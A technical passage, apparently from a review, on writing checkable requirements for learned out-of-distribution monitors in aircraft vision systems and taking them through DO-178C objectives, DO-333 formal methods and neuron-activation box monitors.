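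To measure the mismatch, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three image datasets with nine sets of unfamiliar images and tested two networks on every pairing, giving 54 scenarios. Some sets contained kinds of object that the network had never learned, some contained blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and the rest contained images altered to fool the network. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that always identified them correctly.

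In the 18 scenarios with new kinds of object, this ideal detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It did worse on the other two types, where it also rejected many correct answers. That cannot happen with new objects, because every answer the network gives for them is wrong.

These shares depend on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. If half the test images are unfamiliar, a detector that perfectly identifies unfamiliar images catches 95% of the errors. If only 1% of the images in service are unfamiliar, it catches about 17%, because the remaining errors occur on familiar images.

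The runway experiment shows that the two properties can be almost unrelated. Dario and colleagues counted an answer as right only if the area shared by the network's box and the true box was at least 70% of the total area they covered. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The four-property detector rejected 19.1% of the images and caught errors on 4.1% of the full set. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on about 3.9%. A monitor that used the network's internal values rejected only 10.6% of the images and caught almost as many errors, 4.0% of the set. The four-property detector was deliberately simple, so a better one might catch more errors, but its developers would have to demonstrate that by counting them.

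*Can we Defend Against the Unknown? (2024)* also judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is in distribution. This criterion also affects how the monitor is trained, because the usual training data include images that the network gets wrong. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks got 127 of 50,000 training images wrong. When they left such images out while fitting one type of monitor, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its rejections that were justified almost didn't change.

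Researchers call an input outside the network's scope "out of model scope", but the term also has a second meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System (2026)* applies it to an input for which the network's internal values lack the features its final stage relies on. Those features may be missing even when the image looks normal and the network gives a confident runway position. A monitor can check for them in flight without knowing the true position, but engineers still have to show that missing features are associated with wrong positions. Engineers who use the term in a requirement should state which meaning they intend.

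### Naming quantities and ranges

A requirement is easiest to check if it lists things that the aircraft can measure. In the example below, for the runway detector, the position and attitude limits come from Dario and colleagues, and the image limits are invented.

> The monitor shall reject an image if the aircraft is outside any of these limits when the image is taken: 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, a vertical path angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, a lateral path angle within ±4 degrees, roll and yaw each within ±10 degrees, and a pitch of 0 to 8 degrees nose-down. It shall also reject a raw image with a mean brightness outside 0.20 to 0.85 or a contrast below 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1.

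Contrast here is the standard deviation of the greyscale pixel values. A tester can make one image with a brightness of 0.84 and another with a brightness of 0.86 and know which one the monitor must reject. Cima and colleagues add that engineers can measure such properties separately in different parts of the image, which would help if glare covered only the runway.

Engineers need to justify the ranges separately. Dario and colleagues took theirs from the extremes of the training data. When they brightened the test images slightly, the network's error rate rose from 20.2% to 28.1%, but the detector rejected 81% of the images, most of which the network had handled correctly. Engineers should find out where the network starts to fail and base the ranges on that.

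A requirement in this form misses anything the chosen quantities don't measure. The upside-down runway passes, and so does a clear image in which the network picks a taxiway instead of the runway. An image can also pass if each of its values is ordinary but the combination never occurred in training. A hand-coded check can meet a range requirement exactly, without an autoencoder.

### Naming hazards and test conditions

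Engineers can instead list the conditions that worry them and describe how to reproduce each one. The figures in this example are invented.

> On images of runways that the developers did not use in training, the monitor shall reject at least 99% of the images in each row of the table. It shall accept at least 98% of clear-day images for which the network's runway position is correct.

| Hazard | Test conditions |
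|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility of 300, 800 and 1,500 metres |
| Low sun | Sun 2, 5 and 10 degrees above the horizon, directly behind the runway |
| Dirty lens | Dirt over 5%, 10% and 20% of the lens |
| Sensor noise | Standard deviation of 5%, 10% and 20% of the full pixel range |

The tests need new runways because images of the same runway closely resemble each other. Dario and colleagues kept all images of each runway in the same set when they divided their data into training and validation sets.

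The requirement also has to set a rate for each hazard. Dario and colleagues altered their test images in five ways, at three strengths. The following shares, calculated from their results, are for the four-property detector at the middle strength.

| Alteration | Network errors rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 99% | 98% |
| Defocus blur | 100% | 100% |
| Fog | 76% | 79% |
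| Frosted blur | 16% | 22% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% |

An average over the five would hide the failure on frosted blur. The two columns are nearly equal in every row, so the detector was recognising the alteration and could barely separate the network's errors from its correct answers. Under the example requirement, rejecting a foggy image counts as a success even if the network found the runway in it. This may be acceptable for a rare condition, as Dario and colleagues argue, but a manufacturer that wants its aircraft to land in light fog would need a different requirement.

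Listing hazards restricts the range of unfamiliar inputs, as the learnability results require. The list does not cover hazards that nobody thought of, combinations such as a dirty lens in low sun, or hazard strengths between the tested values. Artificial fog may also differ from real fog in ways that a detector can pick up. If the developers train the detector on the listed hazards, a good result on them is even weaker evidence about unlisted hazards.

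### Bounding the missed errors

The third form refers directly to the danger. The runway example allowed a sideways error of up to 14.5 metres, so the requirement could be:

> Over the stated population of approaches, the probability that the network's position is wrong by more than 14.5 metres sideways for more than one second while the monitor accepts it shall not exceed 1 in 100,000 per approach. The monitor shall interrupt no more than 1 in 200 approaches on which the network's position stays within that limit.

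For single images from a population P, with m as the largest tolerable error, p as the permitted probability and g(x) = 0 meaning that the monitor accepts image x, the first sentence becomes

Pr(|f(x) − Ω(x)| > m and g(x) = 0) ≤ p.

The safety analysis would have to supply the real figures. The requirement must also define the population by listing the airports, times of day and weather that the operator expects, and how often each occurs.

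Without the second sentence, a monitor could meet the requirement by rejecting nearly everything. When Dario and colleagues combined three monitors, undetected errors fell from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, mostly because the monitors rejected 40.8% of the images and so the network was used less often. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted.

The engineers also have to decide whether the bound applies to the network and monitor together or to the monitor alone. The bound in the example covers both, so a better network makes it easier to meet even if the monitor stays the same. A bound on the monitor alone would limit the share of the network's errors that the monitor accepts. In either case, the engineers have to check the requirement again after retraining the network, because the retrained network makes different errors.

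This form does not cover approaches outside the stated population, and it limits only an average. If one approach in 100,000 is to an airport where the system always fails, the system could meet the requirement and still be unsafe at that airport. Engineers can add a separate limit for each type of runway and weather, but each limit needs its own evidence, and demonstrating a probability as low as 1 in 100,000 already takes a great deal of testing.

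A learned monitor needs this third kind of requirement to justify a lower assurance level for the network, because the allocation depends on how well the monitor catches dangerous errors. The other two kinds can support it. Range checks keep the aircraft within the population for which the bound holds, and hazard tests examine conditions that rarely appear in a sample of ordinary approaches. Even together, they give a tester no expected result for a condition that nobody has described, so a manufacturer should not take safety credit for detecting one.

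## Taking a neural detector through the objectives of DO-178C

Once the detector has a requirement that testers can check, its software has to be assessed against DO-178C. The standard sets objectives, which are statements that must be true of the software or the work behind it, such as "high-level requirements are accurate and consistent". Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the applicant should satisfy every objective for the software's level. EASA wants learning assurance for trained models in addition to these objectives.

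An autoencoder can meet all the objectives at level D if its developers organise the work in a particular way. Level C adds objectives on traceability and test coverage that nobody yet knows how to meet directly.

### The number of objectives

Rapita Systems, a vendor of software testing tools, gives these totals. The last column lists the main additions at each level.

| Level | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Main additions |
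|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0 | None |
| D | 26 | 5 | High-level requirements, tests against them, configuration control |
| C | 62 | 8 | Low-level requirements, source code review, statement coverage |
| B | 69 | 21 | Decision coverage, more independent checks |
| A | 71 | 33 | Modified condition/decision coverage, still more independence |

Moving from level D to level C adds 36 objectives, more than half the total. Moving from C to B adds only seven. Holloway and Graydon list three about compatibility with the aircraft's computer and three about whether requirements and code are verifiable, and the seventh is decision coverage. A neural detector's difficulties begin at level C, but one that could meet that level's objectives would also have met most of those for level A.

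### The runway sign classifier

The most detailed attempt to take a neural network through these objectives comes from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, worked out how a network could meet the level D objectives. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, then tried the method on a hypothetical system that finds airport signs in camera images while an aircraft taxis. They considered three variants:

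| Variant | What it does | Level and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Reads signs aloud to the pilot | D, because the pilot can still see the signs and controls the aircraft |
| Safety monitor | Warns the crew at a "do not enter" sign and brakes if they don't react | C, because the pilot can override the braking or turn the system off |
| Autonomy | Supplies sign positions to an aircraft that taxis itself | B or A, depending on the type of aircraft |

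The second variant is a learned monitor, but it guards against mistakes by the crew rather than by another network. The team assigned it level C by judgement, because the study did not include a formal safety assessment. An assessor would particularly want an analysis of unnecessary braking. If a false alarm stopped an airliner on an active runway, the result could be worse than a major failure condition, and level C would then be too low.

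### High-level requirements

High-level requirements describe what the software must do, without describing how. The sign network had to find signs between 10 and 30 pixels high in an image of 128 by 128 pixels, report within 100 milliseconds and get at least 95% of the signs right. These are ordinary sentences, and colleagues can review them in the ordinary way. (Dmitriev and colleagues chose the system-level figures arbitrarily. A real project would take them from its safety analysis.)

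A detector can meet these objectives too, if its requirement names hazards or sets a limit on missed errors. The requirement "Detect out-of-distribution inputs" fails at level D, where requirements must be accurate and consistent, and at level C, where they must also be verifiable. Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C never defines "accurate", so the developers and the assessor need to agree on what it means.

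In the sign study, the team also treated the training images as part of the high-level requirements, because the images largely determine what the network does. Reviewers therefore have to check the images as well as the written requirements. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) made this easier in a later version by tagging each image with the conditions it shows. Their summary of the 552 images lists 228 in fair weather, 108 in rain, 96 in fog and 48 in snow. These add up to 480, so a reviewer can ask why 72 images seem to have no weather tag.

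The check matters even more for an autoencoder, because if hazy images get into its training set, it learns to reconstruct haze and will then accept the conditions it should reject. But even a perfectly tagged set of images does not determine what the detector should do with the next image, so the written requirement still has to specify this.

### Low-level requirements and traceability

Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write the source code from them without further information. DO-178C requires them from level C upwards. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), developers at level A must be able to trace in both directions between system requirements and source code, through the high-level and low-level requirements.

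A brightness check has a short chain from requirements to code. The high-level requirement is to reject any raw image with a mean brightness outside 0.20 to 0.85. The low-level requirement defines how to calculate the mean and compare it with the two limits, and a few lines of code implement this. Every line can be traced back to a requirement.

A very small autoencoder might compress a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers and rebuild it, with one layer in each direction. It has 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 weights and 4,128 offsets, for a total of 266,272 fitted numbers. A low-level requirement can specify that the program multiplies its inputs by the weights and adds up the results and the offsets, and the code will trace to it perfectly. But that requirement can't be traced to the high-level requirements above it, because nobody can identify which fitted numbers make the detector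 reject haze, or show that none of them makes it accept something dangerous.

Dmitriev and colleagues deal with this break by making training part of the system's development. Engineers then hand the trained network to the software team as a design, which serves as the low-level requirements. The idea comes from an example in DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development. Since level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, the missing link causes no problem at that level.

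Level D is equally undemanding for conventional programs. An assessor at that level relies on tests against the high-level requirements and doesn't ask why the program is built as it is. The detector differs from most conventional programs in that nobody knows why its weights are as they are.

### Source code

The code that runs a trained network is short. For the small autoencoder it would look roughly like this:

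```
for each layer:
    for each output j:
        sum = offset[j]
        for each input i:
            sum = sum + weight[j][i] * input[i]
        output[j] = max(0, sum)
score = mean squared difference between image and output
if score > threshold: reject
```

An autoencoder can meet the source code objectives at every level. A reviewer can compare its source code with the low-level requirements in a few minutes. DO-178C requires this comparison at levels A, B and C, and at levels A and B someone other than the programmer must make it.

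Automatic checking is less dependable. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) uses onnx2c and keras2c to convert trained networks into plain C code, and notes that software verifiers have difficulty with neural network code and sometimes return incorrect results. A team that relies on such a verifier should first test it on small networks with known answers.

### Tests within and beyond the normal range

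At level D and above, testers check the finished program against its high-level requirements, first with normal inputs and then, in robustness tests, with abnormal ones.

For the sign network, Dmitriev and colleagues made 500 images of four airports with the FlightGear flight simulator and kept 30% of them for testing. They added about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. A detection counted as correct if the network predicted the right class of sign and its box overlapped the true box by more than 50%. The network got over 99% right on the simulated and real test images combined, above the required 95%.

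The figure does not come from a fully independent test. Early versions of the network did worse on the test images, so the team looked for the causes, added training images for the weak conditions and tested again. This is sensible engineering, but it let the test images influence the network, so an assessor should ask for a final test on new images. The team later trained the network further on the real images, so those images cannot serve as an independent test of the retrained network.

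The robustness tests used poor light, poor visibility and objects that had text but were not signs. In poor visibility, the network passed if it found the sign or reported nothing. A network that never reported anything would therefore pass every robustness test, though it would fail the normal ones. Accepting no report may suit a system that reads signs aloud, but a safety monitor fails if it does not report a "do not enter" sign.

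Normal and robustness tests should be divided differently for an out-of-distribution detector than for the network it monitors. Fog and sensor noise are abnormal inputs for the network, but the detector's function is to reject them, so they belong in its normal tests. Its robustness tests should cover cases such as a black frame, a missing frame or a frozen camera that keeps sending the same clear picture.

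One such test would find a fault in the code above. If a broken sensor sends a pixel value that is not a number, the score is not a number either. In most programming languages any comparison with such a value is false, so "score > threshold" is false and the detector accepts the image. The code should instead accept the image if the score is at or below the threshold and reject it otherwise.

Level C adds tests against the low-level requirements. If the trained network itself serves as those requirements, testers can run the same images through the trained network and the flight program and compare the outputs.

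### What structural coverage measures

Structural coverage analysis shows which parts of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised, so that engineers can find missing tests or code that serves no requirement. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists the coverage required at each level: none at level D, statement coverage at level C, decision coverage at level B, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at level A.

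Suppose a monitor rejects an image if its score is above 0.045 or its brightness is above 0.85. The program first sets the result to "accept" and has one statement that changes it to "reject".

| Test | Score above 0.045? | Brightness above 0.85? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Accept |
| 2 | Yes | No | Reject |
| 3 | No | Yes | Reject |

- **Statement coverage** means that every statement has run at least once. Test 2 achieves it alone.
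- **Decision coverage** also means that every decision has gone both ways. Tests 1 and 2 together achieve it.
- **MC/DC** also means that each condition has changed the result by itself. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the score, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in the brightness, so it takes all three.

If the programmer had typed 8.5 instead of 0.85, the program would never classify an image as too bright. Tests 1 and 2 would still pass, and only test 3 would reveal the mistake. For rules like these, the extra coverage at level A finds real errors.

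### Why it reveals little about a network

The autoencoder's code contains one decision with one condition, the comparison with the threshold. The function max(0, sum) may count as another, but almost any image produces both positive and negative sums. One image that the detector accepts and one that it rejects will therefore run every statement, take every decision both ways and complete MC/DC, which meets the coverage objective for level A.

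If somebody then replaced all 266,272 fitted numbers with random ones, the detector would be useless, but the coverage would still be 100% as long as one image scored above the threshold and one below. The loops are the same for every network of this shape, and code coverage does not measure the numbers, which hold what the network has learned.

Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one randomly picked input covered all of a network's code. They conclude that the structural coverage objectives are achievable but mean little for neural networks, and that developers need another way to look for unintended behaviour.

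Researchers have proposed measuring how thoroughly tests exercise the neurons instead. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) describes measures of whether tests have driven each neuron through its usual range of activity and to the edges of that range. These measures at least depend on the weights. But even if the 32 central neurons of the small autoencoder could only be on or off, they would have 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations. Exercising a neuron also does not show that the detector made the right decision. Dmitriev and colleagues think such measures need more study before anyone can assign them to assurance levels.

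Level C also requires tests that cover the low-level requirements. If the weights are those requirements, nobody can list what the tests would have to cover, so the detector cannot meet this objective even nominally.

### Treating the weights as data

In DO-178C, a parameter data item is a file that changes what a program does without changing its code, such as a configuration table or a database. A neural network's weights seem to fit this description, so a team might hope that only the short program that runs the network would have to meet the full set of objectives.

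Calling the weights data would not help, because the team would have to verify all the program behaviour that results from the file. That is practical for a file with eight limits on image properties, because a tester can try values on both sides of each limit. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for the weights of a large network, so their method treats the weights as part of the design. Calling the weights data would also make level D harder to reach, because the requirement that the file be correct and complete already applies at that level.

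The team has to keep the weights under configuration control, whatever it calls them. All the configuration control objectives apply from level D upwards, and Holloway and Graydon explain their purpose. Every version needs a label, and changes need approval. The team must also be able to retrieve an old version and rebuild it exactly, and make sure that only authorised versions get onto the aircraft.

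For a detector, the controlled set should include:

- the weights, the threshold and the program that prepares the images;
- the training and test images, with their labels;
- the settings and software versions that the team used for training;
- the version of the guarded network with which the team tested the detector.

The autoencoder's weights and threshold should have a single version number and load together, because two authorised files can still be mismatched. Suppose retraining halves all the autoencoder's reconstruction errors. If a mechanic loads the new weights with the old threshold of 0.045, a hazy image that used to score 0.06 now scores 0.03, and the detector wrongly accepts it.

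Ordinary version control handles large image collections poorly. In the later sign study, Dmitriev and colleagues used Git with the DVC extension, which stores the images on a server and gives Git a small text file that refers to them. Configuration control takes extra work for a detector, but nothing in principle prevents it at any level.

### Qualifying the tools

When a team relies on a tool's output without checking it, the team has to qualify the tool, which means showing that the tool can be trusted for that job. DO-330 describes how. It is strictest with tools that could put an error into the flight software, and milder with tools that could only fail to find one. A learned detector brings several new tools with it:

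| Tool | What could go wrong | How to avoid relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training software | It produces faulty weights | Test the trained detector |
| Converter from network to C code | The code differs from the network | Run both on the same images and compare |
| Flight simulator that makes images | The images or their labels are wrong | Check samples by hand, and test on real images |
| Program that tags images | It misses a gap in the data | Review the tags |

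Dmitriev and colleagues found these errors when they investigated failed tests. One common cause of the failures was that their simulator setup had put the boxes around the signs slightly in the wrong place.

EASA's guidance treats training software similarly. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the applicant must identify the training environment but needs to qualify it only if the safety argument claims credit for it, and EASA prefers little reliance on it. Testing the finished detector is a reasonable substitute at level D, but a weaker one at higher levels because tests only sample the behaviour of the weights. Qualifying the training software would not solve this, since even a flawless program will train a poor detector if the images contain no snow.

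### The level C version

*Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposed changing the architecture to get past the level C obstacles. Dmitriev and colleagues then built the safety monitor variant of the sign classifier this way, with two networks that look for signs in the same camera image and a simple program that compares their answers.

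The team made the networks as different as it could:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds signs in one pass | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes places to look |
| Main part | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people developed the two networks. The comparison program passes on the first network's answer if both networks report the same class of sign and the overlap between their boxes is at least 0.32. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

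The team chose a minimum overlap of 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. It measured the overlap on the FlightGear test images and fitted a curve with a mean of 0.66 to the results. By that curve, about 2% of results fall below 0.32, and a stricter limit of about 0.39 would still have kept the system available 95% of the time.

A threshold of 0.32 lets the networks disagree by about half the width of a sign and still pass. If two boxes of the same size are offset sideways by a fraction d of their width, their overlap is (1 − d)/(1 + d), which equals 0.32 when d ≈ 0.52. That may be good enough for reading a sign, but it would be far too much in the runway example, where the limit would have to come from the error the aircraft can tolerate. The study sets a target for availability but doesn't report how often wrong answers get past the comparison.

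The safety argument uses the allocation table's row for major failure conditions, where two independent members at level D can replace one at level C. The table does not establish whether two networks that differ in these ways fail on different images. EASA's ban on reducing levels inside a constituent may also prevent this substitution unless the applicant can put the two networks in separate constituents.

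Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 objectives that level C adds. By their count, they met 14 directly, covered four by testing the networks instead of the finished program, and justified five by the architecture. The five include the hardest ones:

- identifying low-level requirements that do not come from any higher requirement;
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones;
- covering the low-level requirements with tests;
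- statement coverage.

The fifth appears to be coverage of the data and control connections between parts of the program. According to the detailed analysis, ordinary methods could achieve this, but the team did not use them.

The study shows that a small team can produce most of the level C evidence for a real network, but that the same few objectives go unmet each time. It was a research case, not an approval, with a hypothetical system, tests on ordinary computers and no aircraft project involved. An authority would still have to agree that a second network makes up for objectives that neither network meets.

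### Attempts at levels B and A

By August 2026, published work using the objectives of DO-178C had not gone beyond level C. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have shown compatibility with conventional assurance up to that level for selected applications, including the sign classifier. Other recent work still targets low-criticality applications, such as *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Chandrasekar, Gupta and colleagues). In their level A runway study, Paul and colleagues based their argument on the Overarching Properties, not on the objectives of DO-178C.

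Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, suggest a route to higher levels for hybrids of a network and a table, like the one for ACAS Xu. Working with simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems, they ran the network on every entry of the original table and kept only the entries it got wrong. In their best designs, the network was right for at least 97% of entries, and the whole hybrid was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

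This avoids the coverage problem, because the original table is the specification and the engineers have tested every line of it. But the guarantee holds only at the points in the table, and values in flight usually fall between them.

The method would not work for an autoencoder, for the same reasons that rule it out for the runway network. It might suit a learned monitor that reads only a few measured quantities, if someone could first tabulate the correct answer for every combination of their values. The monitor could then use the table instead of a learned model, unless the table was too large for the aircraft's computer.

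### Three detectors compared

The table below compares a range check on measured quantities, a detector with fitted limits on four image properties (like that of Dario and colleagues), and an autoencoder. Each objective applies at the level shown and all higher levels.

| Objective | From level | Range check | Fitted image limits | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, consistent high-level requirements | D | Met: the limits are the requirement | Met: the same, once the limits are fixed | Met if they name hazards or bound missed errors |
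| Normal and robustness tests | D | Met: values on both sides of each limit | Met: images with known properties | Met for the conditions tested |
| Configuration control | D | Met: code and limits | Met: also the images behind the limits | Met: also weights and training history |
| Low-level requirements trace to high-level ones | C | Met: one rule for each limit | Met: one rule for each limit | Not met: nobody can trace the weights |
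| Tests cover low-level requirements | C | Met: a few tests for each rule | Met: a few tests for each rule | Not met: nobody can list what to cover |
| Source code review | C | Met: short, readable rules | Met: short, readable formulas | Met for the code, which leaves out the weights |
| Statement coverage | C | Met, and can reveal errors | Met, and can reveal errors | Met with two images, but uninformative |
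| Decision coverage | B | Met, and can reveal errors | Met, and can reveal errors | Met with two images, but uninformative |
| Independent checks of the design | B, more at A | Met: a second engineer can check each rule | Met: a second engineer can also repeat the fit | Not met: a second engineer cannot read the weights either |
| MC/DC | A | Met: each limit changes the result by itself | Met: each limit changes the result by itself | Met with two images, but uninformative |

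On these grounds, the range check and the fitted limits could both reach level A as software, but the autoencoder can reach only level D. The autoencoder could contribute to a level C function only with an argument like the one for the two sign networks. The fitted limits also need the authority to agree that they are ordinary software and not machine learning.

Whether the fitted limits meet the objectives depends on the requirement. A program that only has to reject images outside four stated ranges can meet every objective at level A. In the runway experiment, however, a detector of this kind caught hardly more of the network's errors than random rejection would have. If it were required to catch 99% of the network's dangerous errors, it would fail its first tests even at level D.

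## Proving properties of a monitor by formal methods

A test shows what a monitor does with one input, while a formal proof can cover every input in a stated set. Testing brightness values of 0.84 and 0.86 checks a limit of 0.85 at only two points, but a proof can show that the program rejects every value above 0.85. This is attractive for an image detector because no test set comes close to covering all the images a camera can produce.

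Proving that a monitor's program computes its rule correctly is separate from proving that the rule catches the dangerous outputs. Engineers can now do the first almost automatically for many simple monitors. The second is much harder for a learned monitor, partly because a proof needs an exact statement of what the monitor must reject.

### What DO-333 lets a proof replace

RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, lists how the objectives of DO-178C change when developers use formal methods, which are mathematically based techniques for specifying and verifying software. According to *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a NASA project summary, applicants can now get certification credit for these methods without first justifying them as an alternative to the standard. In *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, Joyce (2011) describes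 the expectation behind the draft as being that a formal method must be "at least as good as" the conventional approach.

Under DO-333, a proof can replace tests against the low-level requirements and many reviews. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved, and the applicant must state and justify every assumption. Some tests on the aircraft's own computer are still necessary because a proof about a program assumes that the compiler and processor behave as expected.

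Structural coverage is measured by running tests, so it cannot be measured if proofs replace them. DO-333 instead requires evidence that the proofs cover each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flow or extraneous code. This alternative does not help much with the autoencoder, because its developers would still need a complete set of low-level requirements.

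In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller applied three classes of formal method to a two-channel flight guidance system. They meant the studies as examples of evidence for DO-178C's verification objectives and did not attempt a complete certification. The last column of the table below applies each class to the runway monitor.

| Method | How it works | Something it could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | An engineer builds a logical argument, and a program checks each step | A position that passes the satellite comparison is wrong by no more than a stated distance |
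| Model checking | A program explores every state that a model can reach | The switch never reconnects the network while a rejection is active |
| Abstract interpretation | A program calculates ranges that contain every value a variable could take | The brightness calculation never reads beyond the end of the image |

### Generating a monitor together with its proof

NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental vehicles such as drones. An engineer writes a monitor's rule in terms of streams, which are sequences of values over time, and Copilot translates it into C.

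Suppose the runway monitor must raise an alarm if the network and satellite navigation differ by more than 8 metres in five successive images. The engineer defines one stream for the difference, another for whether it exceeds 8 metres, and a third that is true when the second has been true five times in a row. The C program keeps the recent values in a ring buffer, an array in which each new value overwrites the oldest.

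A mistake in the translation could make the C program behave differently from the rule. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, describe a tool, CopilotVerifier, that checks each translation after Copilot has produced it. This was much cheaper than proving the whole compiler correct, and they built the tool in just under a year. The proof has three parts:

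1. The stored values in the C program match the first values of the streams.
2. If the two match at any step, and both then receive the same new input, they match at the next step too.
3. At every step, both raise the same alarms with the same data.

The first two parts together show that the programs always match, whatever the sensor readings are. The tool breaks each part into small logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. For a thermostat that averages five temperatures, it proves five formulas about the starting values and 44 about a step. Thirty of the 44 show that the program never reads outside its array.

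The work found errors in Copilot. In one, the generated code gave the sign of zero as 1, while the language defines it as 0. Other errors involved unsafe use of memory. Copilot's developers have fixed them all.

Scott and colleagues also verified monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. These warned of dangerous mode changes in advance, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The case for flying them included the proof, along with randomised tests and measurements to show that the monitors would not crash or use too much time or memory.

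Engineers who rely on the proof still have to trust the C compiler Clang and CopilotVerifier's models of Copilot and of the compiled code. CopilotVerifier runs Clang with optimisation turned off, so a team that flies an optimised version must also trust the optimiser. The proof assumes that the code that responds to an alarm does not interfere with the monitor's memory.

By default, the tool also treats arithmetic operations on decimal numbers as symbols, without modelling what they compute. It proves that both programs apply the same operations in the same order, but it can miss faults that the programs share. If the rule lets through a value that is not a number, as the detector code did earlier, both programs let it through and the proof still succeeds.

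### Proving that the rule is the right one

The proof would also succeed if the engineer had typed 80 metres instead of 8, because CopilotVerifier checks only the translation, not whether the rule enforces the intended property. Scott and colleagues call the first check verification and the second validation. Engineers can, however, use theorem provers to reason about a Copilot rule as well.

The earlier calculation already provides that reasoning for the satellite comparison. With a limit of 8 metres and a satellite error of at most 5 metres, any position the monitor accepts is wrong by at most 13 metres, which the aircraft can tolerate. This holds for every camera image because the calculation does not use the image. The engineers still need evidence that the satellite error stays within 5 metres, but providing such evidence is a familiar task in aviation.

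A learned monitor has no independent reference on which to base such an argument. Researchers have therefore tried to prove more limited properties.

### Boxes and patterns of neuron values

Some monitors watch a layer of neurons near the network's output. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2019) describes a monitor that records which neurons are on (above zero) or off for each training image the network classifies correctly. The monitor gives a warning when a new image's pattern differs too much from the recorded ones. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2020) describes one that stores ranges of neuron values instead. Both methods were designed for classifiers and keep a separate record for each class.

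A box monitor for two neurons is small enough to build by hand. Suppose six training images, all with correct runway positions, give these invented values:

| Training image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Asphalt 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Asphalt 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Concrete 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Concrete 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Concrete 3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

A clustering program splits the images into two groups, and the engineer takes the lowest and highest value of each neuron in each group. The asphalt box runs from 0.2 to 0.4 for both neurons. The concrete box runs from 1.6 to 1.8 for neuron 1 and from 1.7 to 1.9 for neuron 2. (Engineers can enlarge the boxes a little to reduce false alarms.)

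In flight, the monitor accepts an image that gives (0.3, 0.3), which falls in the asphalt box, and rejects one that gives (1.0, 1.0), which falls in neither box. A monitor with a single box around all six images would have accepted (1.0, 1.0), which is why Henzinger and colleagues group the values first. A pattern monitor would also accept it, since both neurons are on, as they were for every training image.

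The box monitor is easier to check than an autoencoder. It only compares numbers with limits, so a tool like Copilot could generate its code along with a proof. A reviewer can also trace each limit to an image. For example, the lower limit of 0.2 for neuron 1 comes from Asphalt 1. But nobody knows what neuron 1 responds to, so the reviewer cannot trace that limit to a hazard.

The boxes also let us prove bounds on the guarded network's output. Suppose the network's last step calculates the sideways position in metres as 10 × neuron 1 − 5 × neuron 2. In the asphalt box, the lowest possible result is 10 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.4 = 0 and the highest is 10 × 0.4 − 5 × 0.2 = 3. In the concrete box, the result lies between 6.5 and 9.5. Every position that the monitor accepts is therefore in one of these two ranges, whatever the image shows.

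This bounds the position that the network outputs but not its error. If a picture of a taxiway produces (0.3, 0.3), the network outputs a plausible position of 1.5 metres and the monitor accepts it. How often this happens has to be measured.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2021) adds a guarantee against some false alarms. For each training image, the method calculates how far the neuron values could move under any small change to the input, and includes that whole range in the monitor's record. The monitor therefore provably accepts any training image altered by such a change. The guarantee covers only these images and does not show that the monitor catches any dangerous ones.

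### Certified bounds on confidence

A second family of methods comes closer to a guarantee about missed detections. A classifier gives each possible class a probability, and a common detector accepts an image if the highest probability, called the confidence, is above a threshold. One weakness is that a tiny change to an unfamiliar image can sharply raise the confidence.

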